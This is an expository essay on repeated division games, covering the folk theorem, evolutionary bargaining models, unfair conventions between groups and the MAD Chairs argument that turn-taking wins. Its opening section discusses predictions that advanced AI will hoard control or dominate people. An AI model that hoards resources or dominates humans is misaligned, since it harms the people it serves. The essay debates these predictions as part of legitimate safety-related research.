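# Whether more intelligent agents cooperate or exploit in repeated division games

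## Repeated division games and what "more intelligent" could mean

In a division game, several players claim a scarce resource, such as money, hospital beds, road space or computing time, and conflicting claims waste some or all of it. People usually face such a situation more than once. Commuters merge at the same junction every morning, and colleagues share the same few meeting rooms for years. Game theorists therefore study repeated games, in which players face the same choice many times and can respond to what the others did before.

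Repetition allows arrangements that a single round does not. Players can take turns, so that earlier losers win later and average shares become equal. They can settle into a caste, in which the same players win every round and the others lose. Some can form an excluding coalition, which shares the resource only among its members.

In *MAD Chairs*, Santos-Lang and Homan (2025) argue that taking turns, the fair arrangement, wins out over caste and exclusion among players intelligent enough to see their long-run interest. They were answering Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who predicted that machines will treat people like pets, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted that machines will hoard control. These predictions draw on how people treat less intelligent creatures. Santos-Lang and Homan reply that this treatment may itself be a failure of intelligence, in which case the danger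 comes from "intelligence not quite far enough beyond our own". Santos-Lang went further in *Down with the old orthogonality thesis up with the new*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested hoarding as an example of a strategy that very intelligent machines would converge on, whatever their final goals. Santos-Lang considers this falsified because hoarding strategies backfired against advanced turn-takers in a set of computer tournaments.

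One objection is that a selfish agent in a strong enough position will do better by exploiting others. A reader of the post pointed out that the experiments seemed to involve similar agents, whereas real agents differ greatly in strength. Someone born "smart, strong, and Pharaoh of Upper and Lower Egypt" would hoard out of calculation and probably beat any coalition of turn-takers.

The other objection is that sharing pays, but intelligent agents may not find this out. The forum post that announced the MAD Chairs result, *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly*, concedes that an AI unaware of the evidence for taking turns might dominate people instead of collaborating with them, which is why it calls for journalists to publicise the finding. Extra intelligence could make exploitation worse if the objection about power is right, but if the objection about awareness is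 right, it may change little until somebody shows the agents that taking turns pays.

### Four basic games

Most of the evidence comes from variations on four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Chicken, which biologists call hawk-dove, each player insists or yields, and both get their worst result if both insist. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the demand game, both players simultaneously name a share of a total, and each gets that share if the two shares add up to no more than the total. Otherwise, both get nothing.

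The games differ in whether a player gains or loses by resisting a greedy opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a defector gains by defecting in return. In Chicken and the ultimatum game, resisting hurts the player who resists, at least in the current round, so a player who seems certain never to give way can exploit the other's reluctance to resist.

### A worked example

In one example, two players divide a resource worth 1 in every round, and each can share or grab. If both grab, they fight over the resource, waste 0.6 of it and keep 0.2 each.

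| | Other player shares | Other player grabs |
|---|---|---|
| You share | 0.5 each | 0 for you, 1 for the other |
| You grab | 1 for you, 0 for the other | 0.2 each |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Grabbing earns 1 instead of 0.5 against a sharer and 0.2 instead of 0 against a grabber.

Now let the two meet again and again. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It measures patience, or equally the chance that play continues: with δ = 0.9 in the second sense, the players can expect ten rounds on average. Suppose that both share until someone grabs, and that any grab ends sharing for good, a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger. A player who keeps sharing collects 0.5 in every round, worth 0.5/(1 − δ) in total. A player who grabs collects 1 now and 0.2 in each later round, worth 1 +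 0.2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ), sharing is at least as good as grabbing when

0.5 ≥ (1 − δ) + 0.2δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

The 0.5 in the fraction is the immediate gain from grabbing, and the 0.8 is the drop in payoff from a successful grab to mutual grabbing. No other punishment would lower the threshold, because a player who always grabs earns at least 0.2 whatever the other does.

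Suppose instead that the pair have settled into a standing 70:30 split, from which the poorer player could also grab 1 once. That player now compares 0.3 a round with the same grab and the same aftermath. The immediate gain is 0.7, so the deal holds when δ is at least 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The richer player has less to gain from a grab and keeps to the deal from δ = 0.375 upwards. The same sum works for any split:

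| Standing split | Lowest δ at which the poorer player keeps to it | Average number of rounds, if δ is the chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.625 | 2.7 |
| 60:40 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 70:30 | 0.875 | 8 |
| 75:25 | 0.9375 | 16 |
| 80:20 | 1 (out of reach) | no limit |

Patience therefore supports unequal deals as well as fair ones, though equal splits require less of it. A pair with δ = 0.7 can sustain a 50:50 split but not 70:30, because the poorer player would grab. As δ rises, the range of sustainable splits widens almost to 80:20, where the poorer player would do no better than in open conflict. Whether an unequal split lasts depends on the poorer player's own patience. With δ = 0.7, that player will grab if offered less than 0.44, but with δ = 0.95 will accept 0.24.

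Taking turns requires less patience than splitting every round. One player grabs while the other stands aside, and they swap roles each round. The player who stands aside gets 0 now and 1 in the next round, while breaking the arrangement would bring only 0.2, because the other is already grabbing. This rotation holds from δ = 0.25. An unfair rotation can also last. If one player wins two rounds out of every three, the arrangement holds from about δ = 0.64, just above the threshold for sharing equally every round.

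### The folk theorem and its conditions

Both deals in the example illustrate the folk theorem, a general result about equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. According to the theorem, patient players of a repeated game can sustain, as an equilibrium, almost any division that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. That minimum is 0.2 in the example.

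Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version of the theorem, in which players discount the future and punishers would want to carry out every threat. When punishing lowers the punishers' own payoffs, the strategies must threaten anyone who fails to punish, or reward those who do. The worked example uses a simpler argument, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to James Friedman. After any deviation, players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single round. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any deal that gives everyone more than that equilibrium does.

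The theorem requires patient players, and a small change in conditions can end cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a model of players on a social network, where news of a defection travels from neighbour to neighbour. As conditions changed gradually, the group able to sustain cooperation went suddenly from all the players to none.

Sustaining cooperation also requires players to see what others do. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) states the usual assumption that after each round everyone observes exactly which actions the others took. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that a noisy public outcome can be enough if it lets players tell one person's deviation from another's. *CoopEval* (2026), a study of ways to sustain cooperation among language models,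 notes that reputation can support cooperation even when the same two players don't keep meeting, provided that players see enough of their partners' past behaviour and are likely to play again with somebody.

In large groups, however, if the signals that players receive reveal almost nothing about any one person, every equilibrium of the repeated game must stay close to an equilibrium of the single game in every round, according to *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014). In a game like the worked example, players would grab or do something very close to it.

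The remaining condition is that nobody knows when the game will end. If both players know that round 100 is the last, nothing deters a grab in that round. Good behaviour in round 99 then earns no reward, so both grab in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin mention two ways cooperation can survive a known end. A game with several single-round equilibria, such as Chicken, may allow it because players can use the choice among those equilibria as a reward or a penalty in the closing rounds. A small doubt about the other player's rationality can also restore cooperation, since players then benefit from keeping up a reputation for being a little irrational. However, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, depending on the kind of irrationality suspected, any outcome possible in the endless game can result, so allowing for such doubt does not by itself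 narrow down the terms of cooperation.

For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add the condition that players' payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward those who punish without also rewarding the player being punished.

### Why the theorem does not settle which equilibrium players reach

With δ = 0.9, the 50:50 split, the 70:30 split and grabbing forever are all equilibria in the example. The folk theorem shows that each can last once it is in place, but gives no reason to expect one over another, which *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) describes as the theorem's weak point. Game theorists call the problem of working out which equilibrium to expect "equilibrium selection".

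Good players can fail at this step. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may follow an equilibrium that is slightly better for that player than for the others, and that the resulting play may be a poor outcome and not an equilibrium. Suppose two patient players each hold out for the 70 in a 70:30 split. Their claims add up to 140, but there is only 100 to divide. Each takes the other's claim for a grab, so both switch to punishment and end up with 0.2 a round. Either strategy would have been sensible against a partner who expected the same split.

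Santos-Lang and Homan see less of a difficulty. They accept that, under folk theorems, any schedule that promises every player occasional wins is an equilibrium, but they consider such equilibria irrelevant to rational decisions because some of them leave usable seats empty. That objection is fair against wasteful equilibria, but it does not favour 50:50 over 70:30, because both hand out the whole resource. Equality needs some further support, perhaps a convention, a focal point (Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out so plainly that everyone expects it), or a way for the losers to lower the winners' payoffs when the split is unequal. The MAD Chairs argument depends on the last of these.

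### Selection without reasoning

Evolutionary game theory takes a different approach to equilibrium selection, one that doesn't require players to reason. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a teaching page from the university SIUE, explains that players need not be rational. They only carry strategies, perhaps hardwired, and pass them on to their offspring. The standard model is the replicator dynamics, which *Evolutionary Game Theory*, an online history of the field, dates to work by Taylor and Jonker in 1978. If x is the share of the population using a strategy, f is what that strategy earns and f̄ is the population's average earnings, then x changes at the rate x(f − f̄), so strategies that earn more than average become more common. The equation also roughly models people copying whoever is doing well.

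The companion idea is evolutionary stability, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare newcomer can spread. This requires that any newcomer either earns less against the established strategy than that strategy earns against itself, or earns the same but does worse against newcomers than the established strategy does.

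In a single round of the worked example, evolution wipes out sharing. If a proportion x of the population shares, sharers earn 0.5x on average and grabbers earn 0.2 + 0.8x, which is always more. Repetition changes the result. Let δ be 0.9 and let the population consist of conditional sharers, who share until the other player grabs, and players who always grab. The average earnings per round, weighted by δ, are as follows:

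| | Against a conditional sharer | Against a constant grabber |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional sharer earns | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Constant grabber earns | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Conditional sharers earn more than grabbers when they make up over one twelfth of the population, and then take over. Below one twelfth, they die out. Either type, once established, keeps out a few arrivals of the other, so the starting mix decides the outcome without any reasoning by the agents.

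Conditional sharing still doesn't meet the full definition of stability. When there are no grabbers, players who share unconditionally do exactly as well as conditional sharers, so the number of unconditional sharers can drift upwards. If a few grabbers then arrive, they can easily exploit them.

### Four meanings of "more intelligent"

The claim that more intelligent players share more fairly is hard to test until "more intelligent" is defined. Writers on these games use at least four definitions, and not all of them lead to the same conclusion.

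More intelligent can mean more patient, in the sense of a higher δ. The folk theorem implies that cooperation cannot last without patience, but also that very patient players can sustain very unequal deals. But δ is an imperfect measure of intelligence because it depends partly on the situation, including how likely the game is to continue. If the game will probably end tomorrow, even a far-sighted player has little reason to build goodwill.

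"More intelligent" can mean having more memory or computing power. Simple arrangements need very little of either. A grim trigger player only has to remember whether anyone has ever grabbed, and two players who alternate only have to remember the last round. Larger groups with changing members have more to keep track of, and Santos-Lang describes the turn-taking strategy that won his tournaments as too complicated to use without a computer. If that is right, some fair arrangements may be open only to players with enough computing power. A coalition that excludes others can use the same power to keep track of who belongs.

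"More intelligent" could also mean better at modelling others, which covers predicting their moves and telling players who respond to incentives from hardwired players, whose behaviour doesn't depend on what others do. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss an extreme case where two people each submit a computer program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. Cooperation then becomes an equilibrium even in a single round. The simplest way to reach it is with a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. A more robust program cooperates outright with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. But modelling others well also helps a player exploit them. A player who recognises that the other will share no matter what should grab in every round, earning 1 instead of 0.5.

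Finally, "more intelligent" can mean learning faster from experience. The evidence here gives some support to the worry about unaware agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms playing against each other settle on mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs that read each other's code, although cooperative equilibria exist in both. Newer algorithms aim to learn better equilibria. A faster learner of the standard kind would presumably only reach mutual defection sooner, just as speeding up the replicator dynamics does not change the one-twelfth threshold.

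A score on a human intelligence test may reflect several of these abilities, and a bigger language model may differ from a smaller one in all of them at once. Interpreting each model, tournament and experiment on division therefore requires knowing which of the four abilities it tests. For instance, a contest that rewards long memory doesn't show how greater patience would have affected the same players' results.

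## Fair splits and class systems among simple learners

Some models of division use players with almost no intelligence, who always make the same demand, copy whoever earns more, or respond to the last few demands they met. These models provide a baseline. If players this simple also share equally, then equal sharing among more intelligent players is little evidence that intelligence causes it.

Most of these models use the demand game, also called the Nash demand game, in which both players get nothing if their demands exceed the whole. Equilibrium selection is a problem here too. Alexander and Skyrms (1999) point out in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that a rational player who believes the other will demand 10% may demand 90%. Yet in experiments, people playing this simple, symmetrical game split equally.

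In most of the models, the population plays the game repeatedly, but the same two individuals seldom meet twice, and nobody keeps track of who did what. A player therefore can't punish a greedy partner later or take turns with a generous one. Any fairness that appears must come from something other than the threats behind the folk theorem.

### Modest, fair and greedy players

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a small version of the game in his book *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) and set out its mathematics in a later article, *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*. The game has three types of players: modest players always demand 1/3, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3. They meet at random in a very large population.

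A modest player's demand is compatible with every other demand, so modest players always earn 1/3. Fair players earn 1/2 unless they meet a greedy player. Greedy players earn 2/3 when they meet a modest player and nothing otherwise. Average earnings thus depend on who else is around:

| | Where everyone else is fair | Where half are modest and half greedy |
|---|---|---|
| A modest player earns | 1/3 | 1/3 |
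| A fair player earns | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A greedy player earns | 0 | 1/3 |

Under the replicator dynamics, in which types that earn more than average become more common, both populations are stable. In the fair population, no other type can do better than a fair player. In the mixed population, a fair newcomer earns 1/4 while everyone else earns 1/3, so fair players cannot spread. The mixed population also returns to its original proportions if they shift. If greedy players rose to 60%, for example, they would earn only 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.27, and their share would fall again.

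The mixed population wastes a third of the resource, and everyone in it would be better off in the fair population. When two greedy players meet, they destroy the whole resource, and when two modest players meet, they leave a third unclaimed. Greedy players get more than modest ones when the two types meet, but they earn no more on average because half their meetings are with other greedy players.

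Which of the two outcomes a population reaches depends on its starting mix. All three types earn 1/3 when the population is 1/2 modest, 1/3 greedy and 1/6 fair, but this mix is unstable, and a slight disturbance can push the population toward either outcome. Skyrms shows that a population with more than 70% fair players always becomes entirely fair, although many populations with fewer do too.

Alexander and Skyrms measured the odds by running the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points. In their version, players divided ten dimes and could demand any whole number. The last two columns of the table follow from the condition that both types in a mixture must earn the same.

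| Final population | Runs | Proportion making the higher demand | Average earnings, in dimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand 5 | 62,209 | none | 5 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 | 4/7 | 3 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 | 3/4 | 2 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 | 8/9 | 1 |

When Alexander and Skyrms varied the size of the coins the money was divided into, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division. Players with no foresight therefore split the money equally more often than not, and most of the failures are mild. But more than a third of the runs ended in a mixture of strategies that wasted part of the money in every generation.

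### When like meets like

Skyrms found that fairness does much better if players meet their own type more often than chance. If a type makes up a proportion p of the population and the correlation is e, a member of that type meets another member with probability p + e(1 − p) instead of p.

With e = 0.2, the trap no longer holds. Greedy players meet each other more often, so a population without fair players settles at 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy, with both types earning 1/3. A rare fair newcomer meets another fair player in 20% of encounters and a modest one in 50%. It gets half the resource in both cases, so it earns 0.35 on average, more than the 1/3 the others earn. Fair players therefore spread, and Skyrms shows that they take over from any starting mix that includes some of them.

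D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why players would tend to meet others of their own type. Relatives may live near each other and share genes, which could explain it when strategies are inherited, but Skyrms wanted an account that also covered people who choose their demands deliberately. Such people would not all seek out their own type. Fair players do well with each other, but modest players earn the same whomever they meet, and greedy players should avoid other greedy players.

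D'Arms and colleagues simulated these preferences and found that the trap returned when only fair players sought each other out, with the same correlation of 0.2. Greedy players then no longer meet each other more often than they would by chance, so the mixture goes back to half and half, and a fair newcomer earns about 0.30, less than 1/3. When greedy players also avoided one another to the same degree, the set of starting points leading to the trap grew by about 67%. It grew by roughly another 13% when the simulation included a payoff penalty for being choosy, because modest players don't need to be choosy and so avoid the penalty.

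"More intelligent" can mean better at recognising other players' types. In these simulations, that ability helps fair division when fair players use it to find each other, but hurts fair division when greedy players use it to find victims.

D'Arms and colleagues also doubted that the game resembles much of ordinary life, where no referee confiscates the goods when demands clash. They allowed that goods may spoil while people argue, or that a fight may do as much damage as the goods are worth. But such disputes mostly arise between people who know each other and can choose their partners, which is another reason to take selective meeting seriously.

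In his reply, Skyrms described his claim as modest. He had written that correlation offered perhaps "the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice, and he agreed that the model with random meetings explains little. He then proved that small changes to the equations leave the correlated model's behaviour intact, and that several of his results hold if the replicator dynamics are replaced by another rule that favours more successful types. The model can therefore tolerate slight errors in its description, but this doesn't answer the main objection, because D'Arms and colleagues made a large change, cutting the greedy players' correlation from 0.2 to zero or below.

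Another objection, made in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, was that the model gives very different results once it includes a genetic basis for the demands. This matters less if demands spread by imitation, and Skyrms defended the replicator dynamics as a model of imitation in *Reply to critics* (1999).

### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms described a setting in which similar players come to meet each other without anyone arranging it. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid and had each player divide ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours. Every player then copied the demand of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than the player had.

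Fair division took over the whole grid in more than 99.5% of runs, in about sixteen generations on average. It failed only in runs that began with fewer than seventeen fair players among the 10,000. To check that the neighbourhoods caused this, Alexander and Skyrms replaced each player's neighbours with random strangers in every generation. Fair division then took over in only 68% to 70% of runs under either of two imitation rules.

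A patch of fair players grows because of the payoffs near its edge. Players just inside the edge deal only with other fair players and collect 5 dimes from each of their eight neighbours, or 40 in all. An outsider who demands 6 gets nothing from the three fair players opposite and at most 6 from each of the other five neighbours, or 30 in all. The players at the edge therefore have no reason to copy the outsider, but the outsider copies them.

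A player who demands 9 can briefly do better, collecting 45 dimes from five neighbours who demand 1. All the neighbours then copy the demand for 9, but they earn little because they are now next to others demanding 9. In the case Alexander and Skyrms worked through, the fair patch regained its lost ground one generation later and then expanded.

Neighbours on the grid meet repeatedly, unlike the strangers in the other models. However, each player makes the same demand of all eight neighbours and changes it only by copying, so nobody rewards or punishes a particular neighbour. The result also depends on the players being short-sighted, because a player who could work out which neighbours would give way might profit by demanding more from them and less from the rest.

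### Occasional mistakes and the better-informed side

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist Peyton Young models players who look at a sample of past demands and make whichever demand would have done best against it. Occasionally they make a mistake or try a random demand.

Such mistakes can free a population from a wasteful mixture. They can also upset equal division, but that takes longer. Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, the proportion of time that a single population spends in fair division approaches one. Alexander and Skyrms doubted that this explains much, because the wait may be very long. For a population of 10,000 to escape the mixture of demands for 4 and 6 dimes, 1,334 of those demanding 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same time.

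Young's main model has two separate populations, such as landlords and tenants, and members of one always bargain with members of the other. The division that lasts depends on how much each side knows. Suppose a player customarily gets a share x, and a few opponents in that player's sample mistakenly asked for a small amount d more than usual. A player who insists on x gets nothing from such opponents, whereas one who gives way gets x − d every time. Giving way is better once these mistakes make up more than d/x of the sample.

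If the custom is an equal split and d is 0.05, players give way when mistakes exceed 10% of their sample. A tenant who looks at ten past demands gives way after two mistakes, while a landlord who looks at twenty gives way after three. Mistakes therefore tend to move the custom in the landlords' favour. The two sides become equally hard to move when landlords get 2/3 and tenants 1/3, because the thresholds are then 7.5% of twenty and 15% of ten, which both equal 1.5 mistakes.

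If both sides value every extra unit equally, the most durable division gives each side a share proportional to its sample size, so equal samples lead to an equal split. The most durable division in Young's model is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with information serving as bargaining power. If the model includes time preferences, patience also gives a side bargaining power.

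Two equally informed sides share equally, but a side with better information gets more, without either side needing to plan it. This is a problem for the claim that intelligence brings equality. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, examined players who predict how an ordinary opponent will respond to past demands and choose the best reply to that. This cleverness was an advantage in some cases, depending on how well informed the players were about past play.

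### Classes built on meaningless tags

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2000), a later paper by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young, uses a computer model in which players differ in some visible but irrelevant way, such as eye colour. Each player demands 30%, 50% or 70% of a resource. Players remember what their last few opponents demanded, assume the next opponent will behave similarly, and make the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability, they choose at random instead.

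Axtell and colleagues first gave all players the same appearance. Often everyone learned to expect demands for half, and so demanded half. But some runs entered what they call a fractious state, in which players demand either 70% or 30% and never learn to compromise. Demanding half is never the best choice for a player who has met only demands for 30% or 70%, because it succeeds no more often against them than demanding 70% and yields less.

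In the fractious state, players got an average of about a quarter of the resource each, half of what equal sharing would have given them. One such state, among 100 players who each remembered ten demands, lasted over a billion periods. No fixed class of winners formed, because players kept switching between high and low demands as their experience changed.

Longer memory made the fractious state last longer. In a population of ten, with a 10% rate of random choice, players who remembered thirteen past demands took more than 100,000 periods on average to reach equal sharing, and the waiting time grew exponentially with memory length. A short run of unusual demands can fill a short memory and change what a player expects, but it makes up only a small part of a long one. Fair arrangements might depend on memory as a form of intelligence, but these players use it only to predict the average opponent,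 so more of it entrenches what they already expect.

Axtell and colleagues then added the tags. Players could now remember how blue-eyed and brown-eyed opponents had behaved and treat the two groups differently. By chance, blue-eyed players may do slightly better in some early meetings. Other players come to expect high demands from them and give way, which confirms the expectation. Eventually blue-eyed players always demand 70% from brown-eyed players, who always demand 30%.

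No individual can gain by breaking this custom. A brown-eyed player who demands half gets nothing, because half and 70% add up to more than the whole, and a blue-eyed player who demands half gives up 20% of the whole. The custom also wastes nothing. It resembles a caste system, except that the brown-eyed players still get something. Blue-eyed players earn more on average than brown-eyed players, whereas greedy players in Skyrms's mixture earn no more on average than the others.

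In the very long run, equal sharing is still more stable than any discriminatory custom in this model. But the time needed to escape a class system grows exponentially with memory and the number of players, and Axtell and colleagues found that it can be immense even when both are modest. In some of their class systems, members of one or both groups also quarrelled among themselves, where they couldn't use eye colour to decide who should give way.

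### Unfair conventions between groups

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has developed this result into a general account of inequality between social groups. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) argues that fairness is no longer the expected outcome once a model of cultural evolution includes social groups. In a lecture, O'Connor (2025) describes the mechanism as symmetry breaking. In a uniform population, equal division is the only division that everyone can follow by making the same demand. Players with visible tags can coordinate just as well on a rule such as "blues get more and oranges get less".

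*Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, by Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues, summarises three conditions for this kind of inequality from O'Connor's 2019 book: there must be categories, players must be able to treat partners differently by category, and players must learn. Removing any of the three disrupts the unfair convention. Players who couldn't perceive the tags couldn't form classes, so a small increase in perceptiveness can make a population less fair.

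Unequal power makes it easier to predict which group an unfair convention will favor. In the models above, clashing demands leave both players with nothing, and chance decides which group gets more. Justin Bruner and O'Connor instead gave one group a fallback payoff for when bargaining fails. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues did the same with ten units to divide and demands of 4, 5 or 6, and found that the better a group's fallback, the more often it ended up with 6.

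A fallback makes high demands less risky. Without one, demanding 6 does as well as safely demanding 4 only if opponents give way at least two thirds of the time. With a fallback of 3, one third is enough. LaCroix and O'Connor extended this idea in *Power by Association* to groups whose members differ in power. In their models, people who are not powerless themselves can still end up disadvantaged because of their group, even when most members of the two groups are alike.

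Popa-Wyatt and colleagues weakened the first of O'Connor's conditions. Each of their players carries a tag and two demands, one for each tag a partner might show. Players copy more successful members of their own group. In one version, they also have a 2% chance each round of adopting the tag of someone from either group. In another, players sometimes misread a partner's tag. In a third, tags vary by degree, like skin colour, and players can partly alter their own. In all three versions, unfair conventions became less stable when tags no longer reliably revealed who belonged to which group.

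## The MAD Chairs argument for taking turns

In MAD Chairs, unlike in most of those evolutionary models, the same players meet for an indefinite number of rounds, see where everyone sat, and can reward or punish one another. There are n players and m chairs, with more players than chairs. In each round, all players pick a chair at the same time. A player who sits alone wins, and players who share a chair lose.

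Since players outnumber chairs, at least two players must share a chair. At most m − 1 players can therefore win a round, or three out of five players when there are four chairs.

The name MAD Chairs combines musical chairs with mutually assured destruction. In musical chairs, whoever sits down first keeps the seat. Santos-Lang and Homan consider this unrealistic because no fortification prevents retaliation forever. In their game, a player without a seat can always ruin someone else's. They see the same structure in contests for hospital beds, shelf space in shops and chances to speak in a group decision.

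The preprint went through five versions between March and September 2025. Santos-Lang is the only author listed on the latest version, but the earlier workshop text also lists Homan.

### Lifeboats, restaurants and alternating pairs

In *The Lifeboat Problem* (2011), Konrad and Kovenock analysed a game played only once. Passengers on a sinking ship each choose a lifeboat, and those who choose the same boat compete for its seats. If there are enough seats, everyone at that boat gets one without effort. If there are too few, the passengers compete so hard that, on average, their effort offsets the value of the seats. When every boat has a single seat, a passenger gains only by being alone at a boat. MAD Chairs is the repeated version of that case. According to Santos-Lang's post *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly*, Konrad and Kovenock told him they knew of no study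 of repeated versions.

With m one-seat boats and more than m passengers, the best equilibrium has m − 1 passengers each alone in a boat and everyone else gathered at the last one. Nobody gains by switching boats alone, because the winners already have seats and a loser would find every other boat taken. In worse equilibria, the surplus passengers spread out and, as Konrad and Kovenock put it, "spoil the pot" for more of the others. If there are at least twice as many passengers as boats, there is an equilibrium in which everybody loses.

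Passengers who cannot coordinate may choose boats at random. Each then has a boat to themselves with probability (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 32% for five passengers and four boats. If three of the five won each round and they all took turns winning, each would win 60% of the time. A shared rule about who sits where, fair or unfair, can therefore produce many more wins than choosing at random.

*The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) describes a related game in which N people choose among N restaurants every period. They all rank the restaurants in the same order. Each restaurant can serve one customer, chosen at random if several arrive, so crowding doesn't destroy the prize as it does in MAD Chairs. Santos-Lang and Homan argue that a random draw is itself a convention, which the losers could refuse to accept, and that the game underlying such conventions is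 really MAD Chairs.

Turn-taking had already been studied in two-player games. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) examines it in Chicken, one version of the prisoner's dilemma, and the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. In Lau and Mui's strategy, players choose at random until one of them happens to get the better outcome, and then they alternate. Their earlier working paper, *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry*, explains that the random phase both starts the alternation and settles who gets the first good turn. This is enough for two players, but a larger group with changing membership also has to agree on who is next.

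### Debt, caste and turn-taking

Santos-Lang and Homan decide the order of turns by keeping a running account of favours. Before each round, a skill rating like those online video games use to match opponents estimates each player's chance of winning. When one player wins and another loses, the winner's debt rises by the loser's estimated chance of winning, and the loser's debt falls by the same amount, so losing counts as a larger favour when the loser was likely to win. If both win or both lose, only the difference between their estimated chances counts.

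Players also need to agree on which chair is which, so they order the chairs by how often people have picked them. Someone has to break ties for the whole group, because players who broke ties separately would collide. A host or a leader the others trust can do this.

Under the caste strategy, the player with the largest debt takes the least popular chair, the player with the next largest debt takes the next least popular, and so on. When the chairs run out, the remaining players join the player on the most popular chair, and everyone on that chair loses. Under turn-taking, the player with the smallest debt takes the most popular chair, the player with the next smallest debt takes the next most popular, and so on, until the most indebted players share the least popular chair and lose.

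With three players and two chairs, one player wins each round and the other two share a chair. The table shows the first three rounds under each strategy. For simplicity, everyone's estimated chance of winning stays at one third, although a real rating would change with the results.

| Round | Winner if all take turns | Debts of Players 1, 2 and 3 afterwards | Winner under caste | Debts of Players 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
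|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | Player 1 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1/3, 1/3, −2/3 | Player 1 | 4/3, −2/3, −2/3 |
| 3 | Player 3 | 0, 0, 0 | Player 1 | 2, −1, −1 |

In the first round, nobody owes anything, and a random tie-break seats Player 1 alone. If the group takes turns, that win puts Player 1 at the back of the queue. Players 2 and 3 win the next two rounds, and all debts return to zero. Under the caste strategy, the same win puts Player 1 at the front, where each further win increases the lead. Both strategies produce one win per round, the most that two chairs allow, and differ only in who gets the wins.

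Santos-Lang and Homan give another example with five players and four chairs. After three rounds, Players 3 and 5 have won twice, Player 1 has won once, and Players 2 and 4 have never won. In round 4, under the caste strategy, Players 1, 3 and 5 would each get their own chair, and Players 2 and 4 would share one. Under turn-taking, Players 1, 2 and 4 would each get their own chair, and Players 3 and 5 would share one.

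Each strategy is stable when everyone follows it, because a winner who moves to another chair loses and a loser can't win by moving when every chair is taken. Nobody can gain in the current round by deviating, so a fixed rotation and a fixed caste are both equilibria at any discount factor. Unlike equal sharing in the earlier worked example, neither arrangement requires patience, so patience can't explain why players would choose turns over caste.

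### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1

Santos-Lang and Homan instead ask what happens when followers of the two strategies play together. They say a player is "effectively taking turns" if that player gets the same average outcome as everyone else. According to Lemma 1, if every player follows either caste or turn-taking, and the caste players are not effectively taking turns, then the caste player with the smallest debt does worse in the long run than if everyone took turns.

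The proof supposes that somebody else does even worse than this player, here called L, and derives a contradiction:

1. The worse-off player must have a smaller debt than L. Someone who kept losing more than L would be owed more and more, and so would drop below L in the debt ranking.
2. L has the smallest debt of all the caste players, so everyone below L is a turn-taker.
3. Those turn-takers occupy the more popular chairs, including the one that L takes under the caste rule. L therefore always loses.
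4. Nobody can do worse than always losing, which contradicts the supposition. L's results are therefore the worst in the group.
5. Results are unequal, so L's are below average. When everyone takes turns, each player gets the highest average the group can reach, and L would be better off.

Theorem 1 adds the assumptions that players can choose only caste or turn-taking, and that they switch exactly when switching improves their total future results. The theorem states that all caste players then end up taking turns, at least effectively.

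Its proof is by induction on the number of players who are not effectively taking turns. If there are none, nobody has to change, and by Lemma 1 anyone who went back to caste would be worse off. If there are some, the proof starts with whichever of them has the smallest debt and assumes that the others will switch if this player does. By Lemma 1, this player prefers a group in which everyone takes turns, so the player switches and the others follow.

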